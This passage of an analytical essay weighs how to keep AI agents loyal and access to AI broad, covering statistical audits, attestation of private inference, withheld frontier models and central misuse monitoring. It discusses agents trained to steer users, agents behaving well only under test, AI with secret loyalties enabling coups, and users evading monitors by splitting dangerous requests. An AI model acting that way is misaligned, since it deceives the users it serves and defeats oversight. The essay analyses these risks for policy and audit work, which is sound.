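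Krier's argument seems weakest on how users would identify a disloyal agent. Hadfield and Koh note that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimizing, because its goals come from training that even its developers don't fully understand. A more capable model doesn't solve this, since Zhang and colleagues observe that it only pursues its objective more effectively, whether or not that objective is good for the user.

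Suppose a company trains its agent to accept slightly higher rents, and the rents from otherwise identical negotiations have a standard deviation of $40 a month. Someone would need about 28 negotiations with the suspect agent and 28 with an honest one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $30 overcharge at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a $5 overcharge would require about 1,000 with each. Ana renews her lease once a year, so she would never find out. An overcharge of $5 a month would cost a million tenants a total of $60 million a year.

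An auditor could run those tests in an afternoon, although an agent that recognized a test might behave well only during the test. Competition can discourage disloyalty only if somebody runs the tests and publishes the results.

### A remote model that its operator can't read

If the best models are too big to run at home, Ana could still rent one without letting its operator read her messages. Marlinspike now runs a chatbot, Confer, that works this way. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *signals founder is building a private chatbot*, the user's device creates and stores the key that encrypts the conversations. The design follows his 2022 advice to distribute trust instead of infrastructure.

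The model still has to read Ana's message in order to answer it, so ordinary encryption isn't enough. Services like Confer use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it. Attestation lets her app check what software is running there:

1. The company publishes its server software, along with a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
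2. When the server starts, its processor calculates the fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. Ana's app sends a random number. The processor signs a certificate containing that number, the fingerprint and an encryption key, using a secret that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
4. The app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one.
5. If they match, the app encrypts Ana's message so that only the protected software can read it. The model answers inside the TEE and encrypts its reply.

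The random number prevents someone from reusing an old certificate. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) tested a similar design on an Nvidia chip and found that it added negligible delay for large models.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the best-known service of this kind, processes requests too demanding for an iPhone. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists its five requirements. The service must keep nothing after answering, enforce its privacy promises through technology, and give engineers no special way to see the data. It must also prevent attackers from singling out one user and let outsiders verify its software.

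Large companies are starting to compete on this kind of privacy. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a private chat mode that Meta designed so its own administrators can't read the data. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that privacy is central to Meta's new assistant, Muse. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference. This is good evidence for Krier's view of competition, at least on a feature that customers understand.

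### What attestation leaves unproved

A valid certificate shows which software started, but the software may still have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems that the security firm found before the feature launched, eight of them severe. In one, the server read a settings file after the processor had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have added spying software without invalidating the certificate. Another would have let an attacker who broke in once reuse an old certificate indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the technology can work if developers get hundreds of details right.

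Smaller companies have had more trouble. Miller describes two breaches that came to light in November 2026. In one, a provider had left a server in a testing mode that bypassed the protection. In the other, attackers exploited a flaw in software running inside a different provider's TEE. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed a weakness in a third service. Ana won't inspect a server's code herself, so she needs experts to do it, but few experts are paid to do this work.

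Attestation also transfers some trust to chip manufacturers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that attestation separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it. Even Google, which designs its own processors, used AMD's in its first confidential system for its own AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. A handful of chip companies could end up in much the same position as the web's certificate authorities. A company with physical access to its servers can also attempt attacks that outsiders can't. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* argues that the protections are weakest against an operator as powerful as Meta and recommends local AI instead. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also consider AI that runs entirely on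 a device less concerning.

Even with perfect hardware, attestation would have the same limits as any encrypted cloud, because it can't show that the model acts in Ana's interest or stop the operator from closing her account. Private memory may not be portable, either. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a protected memory that works across a user's devices. Even if Google can't read that memory, its agents might be the only ones that can use it.

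Privacy can also increase while operation becomes more concentrated. In June 2026 Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would expand to Google's data centers, the first outside Apple's own. According to Nvidia, the service there runs on Nvidia chips and uses models that Apple and Google built together. An iPhone owner may be able to keep their data private from all three companies while still depending on them for the service.

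But the same technology could let more hosts run closed models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers protecting the developer's model as well as the user's data. In principle, an independent host could run such a model without being able to copy it. Ana could then choose among the hosts the developer approved.

### Models the public can't use

Safety concerns can lead developers to withhold the best AI models, which was not a problem with mail servers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. On June 9 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that Mythos was about seven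 months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would release no new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved.

These decisions strengthen the old pattern, whatever their merits. Competition doesn't help Ana get a model that no company will sell her, and the developer and its chosen partners can use it before she can. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on open-weight models. If they catch up with a withheld model in six months, the advantage ends then, unless governments restrict open-weight models too.

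### What uneven access could lead to

Several writers worry about uneven access to AI for reasons far more serious than rent. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considered whether people could keep their influence over the future alongside misaligned AI. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain about as much. To do this, they would need aligned AI roughly as capable as the misaligned AI.

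Suppose a group seeking power has 1 percent of the world's resources. If everyone's resources grow at the same rate, it will still have 1 percent in a century. If better AI lets the group's resources grow by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grow by 10 percent, it will have half of all resources in about 53 years. If the group's grow by 50 percent a year instead, that will take about 15 years. Christiano also discusses ways the assumption of equal growth could fail. For example, people have to protect their bodies and their environment while they compete, and a misaligned AI may not care about either.

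*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower danger. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, even if no AI tries to take over. The paper includes AI delegates that advocate for people among its possible remedies. But if employers no longer need Ana's work, even an excellent AI delegate will have little to bargain with.

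*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a few people could use AI to seize power. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that replace these people and obey only a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Giving more people capable AI would reduce the third danger, but it would do less about secret loyalties, which could be present in every copy of a popular model.

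Krier acknowledges that agents can make binding deals only if courts enforce them, and that nobody can force a ruler who controls the courts to keep a promise.

### The case for some central control

Giving everyone an equally capable agent doesn't protect against every danger. If one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if they had competent help, a billion users would include about 100 such people. The other users' agents couldn't bargain with them or undo the damage. Krier concedes this. He calls technology that makes such harm possible a "recipe for ruin" and says preventing its use is the state's job.

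Marlinspike objects to how AI companies look for dangerous users. He describes a system that scores everything people do for "badness" and sends the worst cases to human reviewers (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He would rather have developers monitor the models, by training narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behavior and using them to check the general models.

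This seems right for a model that is inclined to deceive people. It does less to stop a person who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, because answering each one may be good behavior. To catch that, the questions have to be examined together. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests, as a compromise, building misuse checks into the process that runs the model and using attestation to show that they are in place. Software could then look for dangerous patterns without any employee reading ordinary chats. Whoever wrote the checks would still have great power over what people could ask, so the list of forbidden uses should be short and public. The checks also wouldn't apply to an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer.

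A company acting alone can't do much to slow dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days. If central control is necessary, it probably has to cover every leading developer, which makes it more important that someone other than those developers can overrule it.

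### What each safeguard would fix

| Safeguard | Cause it addresses | Cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Portable memory | Switching costs that rise as an agent learns about its user | A lack of equally good agents to switch to |
| Public computing power | The cost of hardware, and richer opponents with more of it | Dependence on whoever trains the models, and on the government that rations the computing |
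| Legal duty of loyalty | Providers that profit from steering their users | Disloyalty too small for a user to notice or prove |
| Open weights | Suppliers that withdraw or change a model | The lag behind the best models, and misuse |
| Attestation | Operators that read users' data or secretly change the software | Disloyal training, closed accounts and reliance on chip makers |

Some of these safeguards work much better together. A duty of loyalty needs auditors, and attestation could show that the model they tested is the one Ana is using. Portable memory is more useful if an open-weight model can use it. But none of the five forces Amazon to let an outside agent into its store. That would take a law protecting such agents or requiring stores to accept them.

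### What should happen if each view is right

None of these writers has published forecasts in exactly this form, but their views imply some that people could check.

| View | Prediction | By the end of |
|---|---|---|
| People don't want to run servers (Marlinspike) | Under 5 percent of people who use an agent weekly run its main model on their own hardware, not counting models that came with a phone | 2028 |
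| People avoid servers because of the effort (Buterin) | More than 15 percent do | 2028 |
| Shared functions become points of control (Nottingham and Schneider) | One or two organizations issue the credentials of most outside agents that the 100 largest online stores admit | 2029 |
| Companies close open systems for profit (Doctorow and Wu) | At least five of the ten largest American online stores offer their own agent and forbid outside agents to place orders | 2027 |
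| Competition keeps agents loyal (Krier) | At least three of the five most popular agents can import a competitor's full memory of a user | 2028 |
| Open-weight models keep access broad | The best open-weight model at least matches the best public model of six months earlier on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index | 2027 |
| Training costs concentrate power | The best open-weight model is more than a year behind on the same index | 2027 |
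| Cryptography can replace trust in operators (Marlinspike) | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offers ordinary subscribers its strongest public model with attestation | 2027 |
| Safety requires central control | A leading developer keeps a finished model from the public for more than six months because of possible misuse | 2027 |
| People lose influence as AI replaces them (Kulveit and colleagues) | Labor's share of American national income is at least five percentage points below its 2025 level | 2030 |

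Several of these could come true together. For example, stores might ban outside agents while the agents compete fiercely with each other. A fall in labor's share of income would be weak evidence on its own, because it could have other causes and people might keep their political influence anyway.

Krier's claim that users quickly abandon disloyal agents needs a separate test, because good import tools can exist without anyone using them. Independent auditors could test the five most popular agents every year and publish how much each one's steering costs its users. If he is right, an agent that does badly should either lose at least a fifth of its users to competitors within six months or be fixed by its provider before then.
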